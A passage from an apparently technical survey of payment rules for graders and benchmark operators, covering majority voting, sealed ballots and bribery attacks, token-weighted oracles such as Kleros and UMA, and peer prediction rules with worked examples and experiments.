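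An operator who can predict the median may earn more than one who runs the test. Suppose many honest operators report scores that follow a bell curve around the model's true average. Someone who reports that average without running anything earns between 41% and 79% more than the average honest operator, depending on the setting of *σ*. With HumanEval's spread, even someone whose guess is 1.2 points off earns at least as much as the average honest operator, so an operator might do as well by copying the developer's published score.

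The size of the pool doesn't depend on accuracy either. If all the operators copy the developer's figure, they earn the same on average as if they had all run the test, and save the cost of computing. (When more than half of the scores are identical, *σ* is zero and the formula breaks down, so a working system needs an extra rule for this case.)

Yang and colleagues report that their method reduced the standard deviation to 0.28. This is good evidence that combining many real runs gives a steadier score, but it doesn't show that the payments would get operators to do real runs. The case for that rests on the focal-point argument, which ignores the cost of running the test. The design also screens operators by their past records, which could help if those records contain evidence other than agreement.

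### Sealed ballots and bribes

To stop graders from copying each other, designers usually have them seal their reports. A grader first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the report and a random number called a salt. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but once the grader reveals the report and the salt, anyone can check that they produce the same hash.

Sealing stops graders from waiting to see which side is winning, provided the code is tied to its owner. InfiCoEvalChain computes the code from only the score and the salt. Unless the contract rejects duplicates, a lazy operator could publish a copy of someone else's code, wait for them to reveal their score and salt, and then reveal the same values. Accord includes the juror's own key in the calculation, which makes a copied code useless. Neither version stops a grader from always reporting "good", since doing so doesn't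 require seeing anyone else's report.

Jurors can also choose to unseal their own votes. Schuh points out that a juror who privately hands over the vote and salt gives a briber proof of how they voted. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes an even cheaper bribe, devised by Andrew Miller. Suppose a submission is bad and each grader earns $1 for voting with the majority. An attacker promises $1.01 to everyone who votes "good", payable only if the majority votes "bad":

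| | Majority votes "bad" | Majority votes "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Grader votes "bad" | $1.00 | $0 |
| Grader votes "good" | $1.01 | $1.00 |

Voting "good" now pays more in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. If graders follow it, "good" wins and the attacker owes nothing. Deposits make the attack harder, because the attacker must then promise enough to cover the deposit a grader would lose by being in the minority. Buterin accepts that majority voting may still work in practice, since some people value honesty for its own sake and attackers can't be certain of success.

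### Random juries and appeals

Kleros, an arbitration service on Ethereum, draws jurors at random, with chances proportional to their stakes. Jurors who vote with the majority receive fees and the stakes that the minority loses. According to Schuh, whose design closely follows Kleros, the service has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019.

Random selection makes it harder to target a particular case, but a party can still get a majority on a small jury by chance. Under Schuh's formula, a party with 25% of the stake has about a 16% chance of holding a majority on a three-person jury and a 0.13% chance on a jury of 31.

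Drawing jurors at random doesn't make reading more profitable. Schuh suggests a penalty of two to ten times the fee, or $10 to $50 for a $5 fee. If 90% of cases have the same right answer, a juror who reads is right five percentage points more often than one who always gives that answer. Reading is then worth 5% of the fee and penalty combined, or between $0.75 and $2.75. If reading costs $2, the penalty has to be at least $35 to make it worthwhile. If the right answers are evenly split, reading is worth at least $6.75. Juries therefore suit contested disputes better than bulk grading, where most work passes.

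Appeals enlarge the jury. In Accord, it grows from 3 people to 7, then 15, and finally 31. If each juror is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three jurors and more than 99.9% of the time with 31. Accord pays the jurors in every round according to the final verdict, so a lone dissenter whose vote matches that verdict collects the round's whole pot.

This can help an honest juror only if somebody appeals. With a $5 fee, the first appeal requires $75 up front, including a $35 refundable bond. A client arguing over $2,000 might pay that, but nobody would over a $3 grade. People whose bad work has passed as "good" have no reason to appeal. Members of the final jury are also paid for agreeing with their own majority, so if everyone expects juries at every level to vote "good", appeals change nothing. The tree of graders described earlier avoided this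 problem because it had an accurate instructor at the top.

### Astraea's two reward pools

Adler, Berryhill and colleagues (2018), in *ASTRAEA*, designed an oracle meant to make constant voting unprofitable. Voters place small stakes on statements drawn at random, and certifiers place large stakes on statements they choose. Voters earn money only when the two groups' majorities agree.

Certifiers draw rewards from two pools, one for statements judged true and the other for statements judged false. If the true pool holds 1,000 tokens and releases a tenth of its balance each time, the first true outcome pays 100 tokens and the second pays 90. When most statements are true, this pool shrinks and the other grows, which gives certifiers more reason to look for false statements. Adler and colleagues expect certified statements to end up about evenly split between true and false. Someone who always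 votes "true" would then be wrong on about half of the statements that pay, and would lose money.

This works if most voters are already accurate. If they all vote "true", a certifier who correctly marks a statement as false disagrees with them and loses the whole stake. Certifiers will therefore leave false statements alone, no matter how large the false pool grows. Always voting "true" may become less profitable as the true pool shrinks, because voters earn nothing on statements that nobody certifies. But a single careful voter still gains nothing by disagreeing with the majority.

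Adler and colleagues acknowledge that everyone voting in concert is an equilibrium. Their argument against lazy voters is informal, and their profit calculations leave out the time it takes to evaluate a statement.

### Votes weighted by token holdings

Many networks give more votes to people who hold more tokens, on the theory that large holders have more to lose from bad decisions. Tsoukalas and Falk (2019), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, model a platform that estimates a product's quality by averaging its users' votes, weighted by tokens. Users benefit because a more accurate platform makes their tokens more valuable, but they earn nothing for agreeing with each other.

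Weighting votes by token holdings discourages honest voting. Suppose two equally well-informed users expect a quality of 1, and one of them, who holds 20% of the tokens, sees evidence pointing to 4. Allowing for noise, this user's honest estimate is 2.5, but a vote of 2.5 would count for too little, so the user does best to vote 6. If everyone exaggerates or understates by the right amount, the errors cancel out and the platform's estimate is as good as possible. A single user who votes honestly is enough to make that estimate worse. When all users vote honestly and are equally well informed, equal votes do at least as well as weighted ones.

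Tsoukalas and Falk then let users improve their information through effort. Large holders do make more effort, as the networks advertise, but this is because they own more of the resulting gain. They would do the same if every user had an equal vote.

Total effort is still too low. Suppose one careful grade costs $2 of work and would raise the combined value of all tokens by $50. A user with 1% of the tokens would gain only 50 cents, which doesn't cover the work, although the group would gain $48 after that cost. The model also assumes that the token's price depends mainly on accuracy. On a network that grades thousands of submissions, one careful grade may have no visible effect on the price.

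### The Polymarket dispute

Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, uses an oracle called UMA to settle its markets. Someone proposes an outcome, and it stands unless somebody disputes it in time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Holders of UMA's token settle disputes by sealed vote, and those who vote incorrectly lose part of their stake.

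*SoK*, a survey of such markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes. The top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision.

In March 2025, a holder with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million Polymarket market, according to Schuh. Traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Polymarket called the incident an "unprecedented" governance attack, according to a headline cited in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026). With only a quarter of the votes, the holder needed other voters to go along or stay away. Rahman and colleagues cite the case as an example of voters being afraid to vote for the truth when a large holder visibly backs a wrong outcome. A sealed ballot doesn't prevent this, since large holders can announce how they will vote.

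A rule that punishes the minority makes a successful attack worse, because it takes money from honest voters. The attacker may also have a bet on the outcome that is worth far more than any penalty. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes how UMA's token holders were still deciding Polymarket disputes in October 2026.

### Paying only a broad majority

In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, Beccuti and Schneider (2026) look for a better way to pay representatives who vote on behalf of token holders. Each representative chooses how much effort to make. More effort improves their judgement and attracts more delegated votes. The side with more voting weight wins.

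One option is to share a fixed budget among representatives in proportion to their voting weight, whichever way they vote. They then have a reason to make an effort but no reason to vote for what they believe. Beccuti and Schneider propose paying only the winning side, and only if it contains more than half of the representatives, counted as individuals. This stops one representative with a very large voting weight from winning alone and taking the whole budget.

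When all representatives make the same effort and each expects the others to vote sincerely, voting for the more likely answer is strictly the best choice under the new rule. The rule can sometimes support more effort too. In an example with three representatives, accuracy rises from 86.2% to 91.2% for the same budget. But each representative's earnings after the cost of effort fall from 0.133 to 0.083, so they would all prefer the less accurate equilibrium, which the new rule also allows.

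Paying graders for agreeing with the majority also allows equilibria in which everyone accepts or everyone rejects, whatever the evidence. A fixed budget buys less effort from each person as the group grows. With the same budget and 101 representatives making equal efforts, Beccuti and Schneider's bound limits accuracy to about 60%.

For a buyer of grades, the hardest assumption to meet is that voting weight exactly reflects effort. Token holders would have to know who had done the work and delegate their votes accordingly, but they might reward fame or past luck instead. A buyer who could observe effort exactly could pay for it directly.

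### When the token's price falls

Graders who earn payment tokens usually pay for electricity, computing or their own living costs in ordinary money. For them, the effort condition is

*token price × extra tokens earned by careful work ≥ cost of care in dollars*

In the earlier example with 90% good work, a gain or loss of 20 tokens per vote was just enough to cover the $2 cost of reading when each token was worth $1. If the price falls to 50 cents, reading brings in only an extra $1, so honest grading is no longer an equilibrium. Always reporting "good" is still an equilibrium because graders who do so have no costs to cover.

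InfiCoEvalChain fixes its reward pool at 100 tokens to limit inflation. With ten operators, each earns ten tokens on average, worth $10 if the token price is $1 but only $1 if it is ten cents. If a real run costs $2, operators at the lower price can avoid a loss only by leaving or by taking part without running the test.

A lower token price also makes deposits less of a deterrent and votes cheaper to buy. Rahman and colleagues warn of a possible spiral in which successful attacks push the price down and make further attacks cheaper. Schuh counters that attackers have to hold the token themselves and lose money when it collapses, but an attacker with a large enough outside bet can afford that loss.

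Accord lets each pool of jurors choose separate tokens for fees and deposits, including tokens pegged to the dollar. Using a pegged token for both removes most of the price risk. But graders then no longer gain when the network succeeds, and in Tsoukalas and Falk's model that gain is their only reason to make an effort.

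## Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

To stop graders from earning full pay by always reporting "good", a buyer can estimate how often two graders would match without reading the work and pay only for agreement above that level. The estimate requires several submissions per grader, because a single pair of matching grades doesn't show whether anyone read the work.

### Earlier rules for a single submission

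Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. Under their rule, the buyer turns each grader's report into a forecast of another grader's report and pays according to how well it predicts that report. If 70% of submissions are good and careful graders are right 80% of the time, a grader who finds a submission good should expect a careful colleague to report "good" with 74% probability, and one who finds it bad should expect this with 42% probability. The buyer scores the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula that on average pays forecasters most for stating what they really believe. As long as colleagues are honest, a false report produces a worse forecast and lower expected pay.

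Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but typically not the best-paid one, as Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016). In the example, under a common scoring rule with a maximum of 1, honest graders score 0.58 on average and graders who all report "good" score 0.87. Later work changed the payments to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the buyer still had to know all the underlying probabilities.

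Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require that knowledge. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. People earn the most in the equilibrium where everyone answers honestly. But the proof requires the number of people answering each question to grow without limit, as Dasgupta and Ghosh observe, and a buyer of grades may be able to afford only three per submission.

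*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) summarises a result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that shows why later designers turned to several submissions. With one submission, two graders and two possible grades, any rule that asks only for grades and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

### The Dasgupta and Ghosh rule

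Dasgupta and Ghosh score each report in three steps:

1. The buyer picks a reference grader, someone else who graded the same submission.
2. The agreement term is 1 if the two grades match and 0 if they don't.
3. The buyer takes some other submissions that only the first grader judged, and an equal number that only the reference grader judged. If *a* and *b* are the shares of "good" in these two sets of reports, the chance term is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

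The score is the agreement term minus the chance term, and the grader's pay is the score times a scale in dollars. If a grader reports "good" for 80% of the other submissions and the reference grader does so for 60%, the chance term is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A match then scores 0.44 and a mismatch scores −0.56.

The two sets of submissions must not overlap. When two people grade different submissions, they aren't judging the same work's quality, so only their grading habits determine how often their reports match. In the simplest version, each set contains one submission. The grader gains a point for matching the reference grader on the shared submission and loses a point if their reports on the two separate submissions match.

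If everyone always reports "good", both terms are 1 and the score is zero. A lone grader who always reports "good" among honest colleagues also averages zero. If those colleagues report "good" 62% of the time, the lazy grader matches them on 62% of shared submissions, and the chance term also averages 62%. The two terms cancel in the same way for a grader who tosses a coin, even if the coin is weighted to produce the right share of "good".

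### What reading is worth

If both graders read, and each is right with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². When a share *P* of submissions is good, each reports "good" with probability *g* = *pP* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *P*), so the chance term averages *g*² + (1 − *g*)². Subtracting one from the other gives

*average score = 2g(1 − g) − 2p(1 − p) = 2(2p − 1)²P(1 − P)*

Dasgupta and Ghosh's published proof leaves out the factor of 2. This doesn't affect their theorems, but a buyer who used their version would set the scale twice as high as necessary.

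With graders who are right 80% of the time and a reading cost of $2, the figures are:

| Share of submissions that are good | Agreement | Chance agreement | Average score | Scale at which reading breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.5000 | 0.1800 | $11.11 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.5288 | 0.1512 | $13.23 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.6458 | 0.0342 | about $58.50 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 0.6729 | 0.0071 | about $281 |

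At these scales, a careful grader earns exactly $2 per submission on average, which only offsets the effort of reading it, so the buyer has to set the scales somewhat higher to make reading strictly better than guessing.

The required scale rises steeply when nearly all the work is good, but it stays finite, which is not always true under majority payment. Suppose 95% of submissions are good and a grader judges one to be bad. A careful colleague will report "bad" on that submission only 30% of the time, so a rule that pays for matching would pay more on average for a false "good" than for an honest "bad". But colleagues report "bad" on 23% of submissions overall, so under the chance-corrected rule an honest "bad" earns 0.07 points on average and a false "good" loses 0.07.

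The break-even scale depends heavily on accuracy, because the factor (2*p* − 1)² combines the grader's own accuracy with the reference grader's. When 70% of the work is good, the break-even scale is $7.44 if graders are right 90% of the time and $119 if they are right 60% of the time.

Individual payments are also very noisy. Under the simplest version, when 95% of the work is good and the scale is $58.50 per point, a careful grader gains $58.50 on 24% of submissions, loses $58.50 on 21% and gets nothing on the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score to avoid negative payments, but at this scale, that would add $58.50 per submission to the buyer's bill. A later section covers cheaper ways to turn scores into payments.

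### What Dasgupta and Ghosh prove

Dasgupta and Ghosh first prove that, if payments are scaled up enough, it is an equilibrium for all graders to make full effort and report honestly. They then prove that no other equilibrium pays any grader more. In one other equilibrium, graders earn just as much by reading carefully and reporting the opposite of what they find, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and risky. Uninformative equilibria still exist, but graders score zero in them.

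The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Each submission is good or bad, independently of the others and with the same probability.
- Effort is all or nothing, or else accuracy rises in proportion to its cost. With full effort, graders are right more than half the time.
- Graders' errors are independent. Shared cheap signals break this assumption, as the next section explains.
- Submissions look alike until someone reads them. If graders can recognise the hard ones, they have a reason to skip those and read only the easy ones.
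- Graders don't know who their reference graders are, and expect them to be equally accurate on every submission.
- Each report counts equally often in the chance terms. In the version that uses all of a grader's other reports, the buyer can arrange this if the number of submissions is at least the square of the number each person grades, such as 25 submissions for people who grade five each.
- Graders care only about their average pay.

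A third theorem deals with the uninformative equilibria. If every grader has some chance, however small, of having a trusted grader as their reference, everyone guessing is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibria left are full effort and possibly the one with reversed reports, which now pays less. The buyer doesn't need to know which graders are trustworthy.

This result is weaker than it sounds when reading takes effort, because the proof lets the buyer raise the scale as far as necessary. Suppose 1% of reference graders are trusted and right 80% of the time, and everyone else is guessing. If 70% of the work is good, reading earns 0.0015 points instead of 0.1512, so the scale has to be about $1,323 instead of $13.23.

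A fixed scale also leaves a tipping point. At $20 per point, reading is worthwhile only if at least 66% of the possible reference graders also read. If fewer do, the remaining readers do better by stopping too. The group then ends up earning nothing. Its members would be better off if everyone had kept reading, but no grader can fix this by resuming alone.

### More than two grades

The same subtraction can fail when there are three or more possible grades. Suppose two careful graders' reports on the same submission have these probabilities:

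| | Second reports "poor" | Second reports "good" | Second reports "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports "poor" | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| First reports "good" | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| First reports "excellent" | 5% | 15% | 10% |

A grader who finds a submission excellent and says so has a 33% probability of matching an honest colleague, compared with 30% by chance. If the grader reports "good" instead, the probability is 50%, compared with 40% by chance. The false report therefore earns 0.10 points on average, and the honest one earns 0.03.

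Shnayder and colleagues prove that the direct extension works when one grader's finding a grade makes each of the other grades less likely to be what another grader finds. Unordered labels such as "dog", "cat" and "beaver" may meet this condition. Grades on a scale often don't, because graders of the same work tend to find neighbouring grades. Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades on a large online course platform violated the condition.

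Their alternative, correlated agreement, also gives credit for near misses. For each pair of grades *i* and *j*, the buyer looks at the sign of

*Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)*

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that two careful graders give a submission those two grades. The sign is positive if the pair occurs more often than chance would produce. In the table, this is true of all three exact matches and of "good" with "excellent" (15% against 12%). The grader gains a point if the two reports on a shared submission form a positive pair, and loses a point if two reports on separate submissions do. Honest graders form positive pairs 80% of the time on shared submissions and 58% of the time on separate ones, for an average score of 0.22.

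Shnayder and colleagues call the resulting guarantee informed truthfulness. No set of strategies pays more than honest reporting, and any strategy that ignores the work pays strictly less. Other strategies that use what the grader found may still pay as much as honest reporting. In the example, a grader who reads everything but reports "good" for excellent work also scores 0.22, so the rule pays nothing extra for telling good work from excellent. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition that rules out such ties: no two grades may have the same pattern of positive and negative pairs.

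The rule works with as few as two graders and three submissions. The buyer has to know which pairs are positive, but not how large their values are. A buyer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from reports on many submissions, but the guarantee then holds only approximately and with high probability.

### Paying more for rare matches

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, divide by chance agreement instead of subtracting it. If *R*(*x*) is the share of all reports, on all submissions, that give the answer *x*, a grader who reports *x* scores

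*1/R(x) − 1 for a match with a peer on the same submission, and −1 otherwise*

An earlier version used a fixed list of expected frequencies, which allowed graders to collude on the rarest answer and collect its high reward. Calculating *R* from the reports prevents this, because if everyone gives the same answer, that answer's share of the reports is 1 and the score is zero.

In the example with 95% good work and 80% accuracy, 77% of careful reports are "good". A match on "good" earns 0.30 points and a match on "bad" earns 3.35. Always reporting "good" averages zero points, while reading the work averages 0.097, so the break-even scale is about $20.71 per point, compared with $58.50 for the subtraction rule. At that scale, a match on "bad" pays about $69, a match on "good" pays about $6, and a mismatch costs the grader $20.71.

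This rule allows some correlation between neighbouring answers, but it requires what Radanovic and colleagues call the self-predicting condition. When a grader finds an answer, the probability that a peer finds the same answer must rise by a larger proportion than the probability that the peer finds any other answer. The three-grade example fails this condition because finding a submission excellent raises the chance that a peer finds it excellent by 11% and the chance that a peer finds it good by 25%.

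The rule needs many submissions to tolerate much correlation. If the rarest answer has a 5% probability, ten submissions are enough to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium only when the proportional rise for any other answer is at most 19% of the rise for the grader's own. With 100 submissions, the limit is 96%. With two, the rule is equivalent to Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

Lazy peers reduce the reward here too. In an example from Radanovic and colleagues, an honest grader expects 0.5 points when everyone is honest, but only 0.08 when 90% of the others answer at random. Honest grading still earns more than guessing, but the buyer would have to pay more than six times as much per point to compensate for the same effort.

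### Honesty as a dominant strategy

Yuqing Kong's determinant-based rule offers a stronger guarantee and needs only a finite number of submissions. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, describe how it works. The buyer divides the submissions that two graders share into two halves. For each half, with two possible grades, the buyer calculates

*D = (both "good") × (both "bad") − (only the first "good") × (only the second "good")*

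where each bracket is a number of submissions. This is the determinant of the two-by-two table of reports. Each grader's score is the product of the two values of *D*, multiplied by a constant. If either grader's reports are unrelated to the other's, *D* averages zero.

If a grader uses the same strategy on every submission, reporting their findings honestly pays at least as much on average as altering or ignoring them, whatever strategy the other grader uses. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, and the buyer doesn't need to know how common good work is or which grades tend to go together. Aznag and colleagues cite a 2026 note in which Rafael Frongillo finds that honesty remains optimal even if graders coordinate their own reports across submissions.

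However, doing the work is not a dominant strategy. If the other grader always reports "good", a grader scores zero whether or not they read the submission, so reading it wastes $2.

The rule is also expensive when quality varies little. Scaled to a maximum of 1, its average score for careful graders is 16[(2*p* − 1)²*P*(1 − *P*)]². Because of the outer square, the cost rises sharply when most of the work is good or most of it is bad. Reading four submissions takes $8 of effort. If graders are 80% accurate, the break-even scale for the set is about $87 when 70% of the work is good and about $1,710 when 95% is.

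Aznag and colleagues also found the version of the rule with the least variable payments. For four submissions, it comes down to a short list:

- 8/3 if both graders report "good" on two submissions and "bad" on the other two, or if they disagree on all four with each reporting "good" twice
- −4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of reports occurs once
- 0 in every other case

If careful graders are 80% accurate and 70% of the work is good, they receive a nonzero payment only 13% of the time. In those cases, at the break-even scale, they gain about $233 or lose about $117.

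The main result of the paper concerns how few submissions such a guarantee can work with. Aznag and colleagues consider scores whose average is zero when reports are unrelated and never rises when either grader distorts their findings, whatever the relationship between the two graders' findings. For a fixed number of submissions, they prove that:

- with three or fewer, the only such score is always zero on average
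- with four or five and two possible grades, Kong's rule is the only one, apart from changes of scale and different ways of calculating a payment with the same average
- with six or more, others exist

Kong has since extended the result to any number of possible grades, *n*. No useful rule of this kind exists for fewer than 2*n* submissions, so a five-point scale needs at least ten submissions.

This doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh, whose rule works with three submissions. They assume that careful graders are right more than half the time, so two graders who read the submissions agree more often than chance. Their score turns negative if one grader's findings tend to be the opposite of the other's, while Kong's treats both agreement and opposition as informative. A buyer who is confident that careful graders are right more than half the time can use fewer submissions.

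Varying the number of submissions can lower the average number required to three, but it can also give graders a new reason to misreport. In one design by Aznag and colleagues, the payment grows with the number of submissions a grader takes to repeat their first grade, so a grader can earn more by deliberately avoiding that grade.

### Ranking submissions

Graders can also rank submissions instead of grading each one. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a grader one point for each pair of submissions that the grader and a peer put in the same order, and deduct a point for each pair they put in the opposite order. With five submissions there are ten pairs, so agreeing on eight and disagreeing on two earns 6 points.

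The rule doesn't need a correction for chance. Before anyone reads two submissions, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if 95% of submissions are good. Someone who ranks at random therefore agrees with a careful peer on half the pairs and gets an average score of zero. But if nearly all the work is of similar quality, careful graders may struggle to order it, and the reward for reading will be small.

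Chen and colleagues assume that submissions are interchangeable before anyone reads them, that there are no ties, and that graders are more likely to see any two submissions in the right order than in the wrong one. They prove that, under these assumptions and if the peers are honest, an honest grader is at least as likely to reach any target score as someone who reports a different ranking. This property matters for graders who dislike risk and for those who only need to pass a threshold, such as a minimum score for being rehired. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) pursues the same property for ordinary grades.

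The result doesn't rule out collusion. If all graders list submissions in the order they appear on the screen, they agree on every pair and get the maximum score. The buyer can prevent this by shuffling and relabelling the submissions separately for each grader. Chen and colleagues prove that graders then earn the most when everyone is honest, and that the only other way to earn as much is for everyone to reverse their ranking. Relabelling doesn't help if graders can rank by some other visible feature, such as the authors' institutions.

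In simulations with 25 graders and 30 items, honest rankings had the advantage the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues also used existing data on people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The real rankings scored higher than random ones at most thresholds, but not all. Nobody in the sushi data was paid under the rule, so the results show how it scores real opinions but not how people would behave if it determined their pay.

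### Experiments with people

Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction rule in *Trick or Treat* (2014). Participants played a repeated game in real time, and the researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from their successive reports. Players coordinated on uninformative reports. Most players told the truth in a comparison condition without peer prediction, so the payment rule made reports worse.

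The game gave players their information without making them work for it, so it tested honesty rather than effort. Its payment rules also scored each report without subtracting the agreement expected from other tasks. The experiment is strong evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium, but it doesn't show what they do when such an equilibrium pays nothing. Shnayder and colleagues cite relevant simulations of learning in which honesty was much more stable under rules that made it the best-paid option.

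Other experiments had more encouraging results. Radanovic and colleagues cite one in which online workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for agreeing with one random peer raised accuracy more than a bonus for matching known answers did. In another counting task, the original Peer Truth Serum corrected a bias caused by an initial suggested number. Shnayder and colleagues note that uninformative reporting didn't appear to be a problem in that study, but the task had many possible answers, which makes it harder to coordinate on one. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that on a platform for public opinion polls, peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

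Radanovic and colleagues tested their rule in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Students took three programming quizzes and then graded classmates' answers with the correct solutions in front of them. They earned bonus points in one of three ways: a constant reward, a reward for matching a peer, or the Peer Truth Serum. Three groups rotated through these schemes, and the researchers compared the students' grades with those of the teaching assistants.

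On the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial answers, and the researchers found no significant differences. For the third they raised the number to ten:

| Reward on the third quiz | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Truth Serum | 16 | 6.88% |
| Matching a peer | 16 | 10.48% |
| Constant | 14 | 11.98% |

The differences between the Peer Truth Serum and the other two schemes had *p*-values of 0.026 and 0.0497, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Each scheme also had a different group of students on any one quiz, so the third result may partly reflect who was in each group. The evidence weakly favours the rule, and a larger trial could easily overturn that finding.

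In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes used much more data (three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX) but simulated the payments instead of making them. Rewards varied less under correlated agreement than under the other rules they examined. Under all the rules, though, the gain from effort was fairly small, because students who graded the same work often disagreed.

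## When graders can agree on something easier than quality

The chance-corrected rules work only if graders who skip the reading have nothing to agree on. Most submissions have features that graders can check without reading, such as an essay's length or formatting. Graders who all report the same feature match each other more often on shared submissions than on separate ones, which the rules reward.

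Suppose half of the submissions are longer than two pages, and graders report "good" for those and "bad" for the rest. Two such graders always match on a shared submission and match half the time on separate ones, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Careful graders who are 80% accurate average only 0.1512 when 70% of the work is good. At $13.23 per point, careful graders just cover the $2 cost of reading, while those who report length keep about $6.61 per submission. Paying more per point widens the gap.

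Length doesn't have to say anything about quality for this to work, and it doesn't have to split the submissions evenly. Any free feature present in between about 8% and 92% of them scores higher than careful reading. The other rules from the previous section have the same weakness (scores are comparable only within a row):

| Rule | Everyone reads | Everyone reports length |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting chance agreement | 0.15 | 0.50 |
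| Peer Truth Serum | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Kong's determinant-based rule, scaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Kong's rule makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, but only compared with distorting or ignoring what the grader found by reading. The guarantee doesn't cover a grader who reports length instead, because that is different information.

Reading is still an equilibrium in this example, but a fragile one. If length is unrelated to quality, a lone grader who reports length among careful readers scores zero on average. At $20 per point, reading beats guessing as long as no more than 34% of the possible reference graders guess. If they report length instead, the remaining readers do better by joining them once about 8% have switched. Raising the payment per point cannot lift that threshold above 23%.

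### Why the buyer can't rule it out

Gao and colleagues prove that no payment formula of this kind can guarantee a solution to the problem. Their theorems cover rules that use only graders' reports, work with any number of graders from three up, and don't require the buyer to know how graders' findings are distributed. They say a rule can elicit a signal if there is an equilibrium in which every grader reports that signal honestly.

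Their Theorem 1 states that for every such rule, there are situations in which honest grading is not the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. The proof takes two signals that the rule can elicit, one of which pays every grader at least as much as the other and pays somebody more. Suppose the buyer wants the lower-paid signal and graders can observe both. Payments depend only on the reports, so graders still do better by reporting the signal that the buyer doesn't want. If the rule has no such pair of signals, then honest grading already pays no better than reporting another signal.

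Theorem 2 adds the cost of reading. If observing quality takes effort and observing the other signal takes none, honest grading can be worse for every grader than another equilibrium. Reporting the other signal only has to earn graders as much as reporting quality, and it always does if the two have the same statistical pattern. In the running example, careful graders report "good" 62% of the time and agree on 68% of shared submissions. A visible feature that produced the same figures would earn graders the same payments and save them $2 per submission.

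The theorems don't cover rules that require the buyer to know the distribution, such as the original peer prediction rule of 2005, but even that knowledge doesn't fully protect the buyer. Graders could agree on a calculation that labels 70% of titles "good", and then each reverse a random 20% of the results. Their reports would have the same distribution as honest ones. This would take an organised conspiracy, whereas graders can drift into rewarding length or neat formatting without communicating.

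Both theorems prove only that bad situations can exist. A particular grading job may have no low-effort signal that pays well, or graders may never settle on the same one. However, the buyer can't tell from the reports alone whether a job is one of the bad ones.

### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

A trusted grade reflects quality, so comparing reports with a few trusted grades favours reading the work over reporting its length. The buyer can pay for the unchecked reports through peer prediction or with a constant sum. Gao and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that, under a condition that most known peer-prediction rules meet, the constant payment needs no more checks and often needs fewer, even though peer prediction uses information that the constant payment ignores.

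Suppose the buyer pays $50 per point and scores each checked report by its chance-corrected agreement with a perfect trusted grade. A careful grader then averages 0.252 points, or $12.60, per checked report, while a grader who reports length averages zero. If unchecked reports earn a constant payment, the minimum check rate is 2 ÷ 12.60, or about 16%.

Now suppose the buyer uses the chance-corrected rule for unchecked reports, also at $50 per point. These reports earn $7.56 on average if everyone reads and $25 if everyone reports length. For honest grading to be the better-paid equilibrium, the check rate *p* has to satisfy

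*12.60p + 7.56(1 − p) − 2 ≥ 25(1 − p)*

which requires checking about 65% of reports. The buyer could instead try to break up the length equilibrium by making it worthwhile for a single grader to leave it. That grader would give up $25 on every unchecked report, so this takes a rate of about 72%. Smaller peer payments bring both figures down towards 16%, and they reach it when the peer payments are zero.

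In the proof, the checks must make up for the effort of reading whether graders receive a constant payment or are paid by peer prediction. With peer prediction, the checks must also outweigh what graders earn by agreeing on the easier signal. A constant payment also gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes careful grading a dominant strategy rather than only the best-paid equilibrium.

The condition is that, if reading took no effort and there were no checks, reporting the easier signal would be an equilibrium and would pay everyone at least as much as reporting honestly. Gao and colleagues show that this holds for output agreement, the main chance-corrected rules and several rules that also ask graders to predict each other's reports. They assume that each grader treats all submissions alike, and that the easier signal takes no effort and divides submissions evenly among the possible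 grades. They point out that graders can always compute such a signal from the submission's description.

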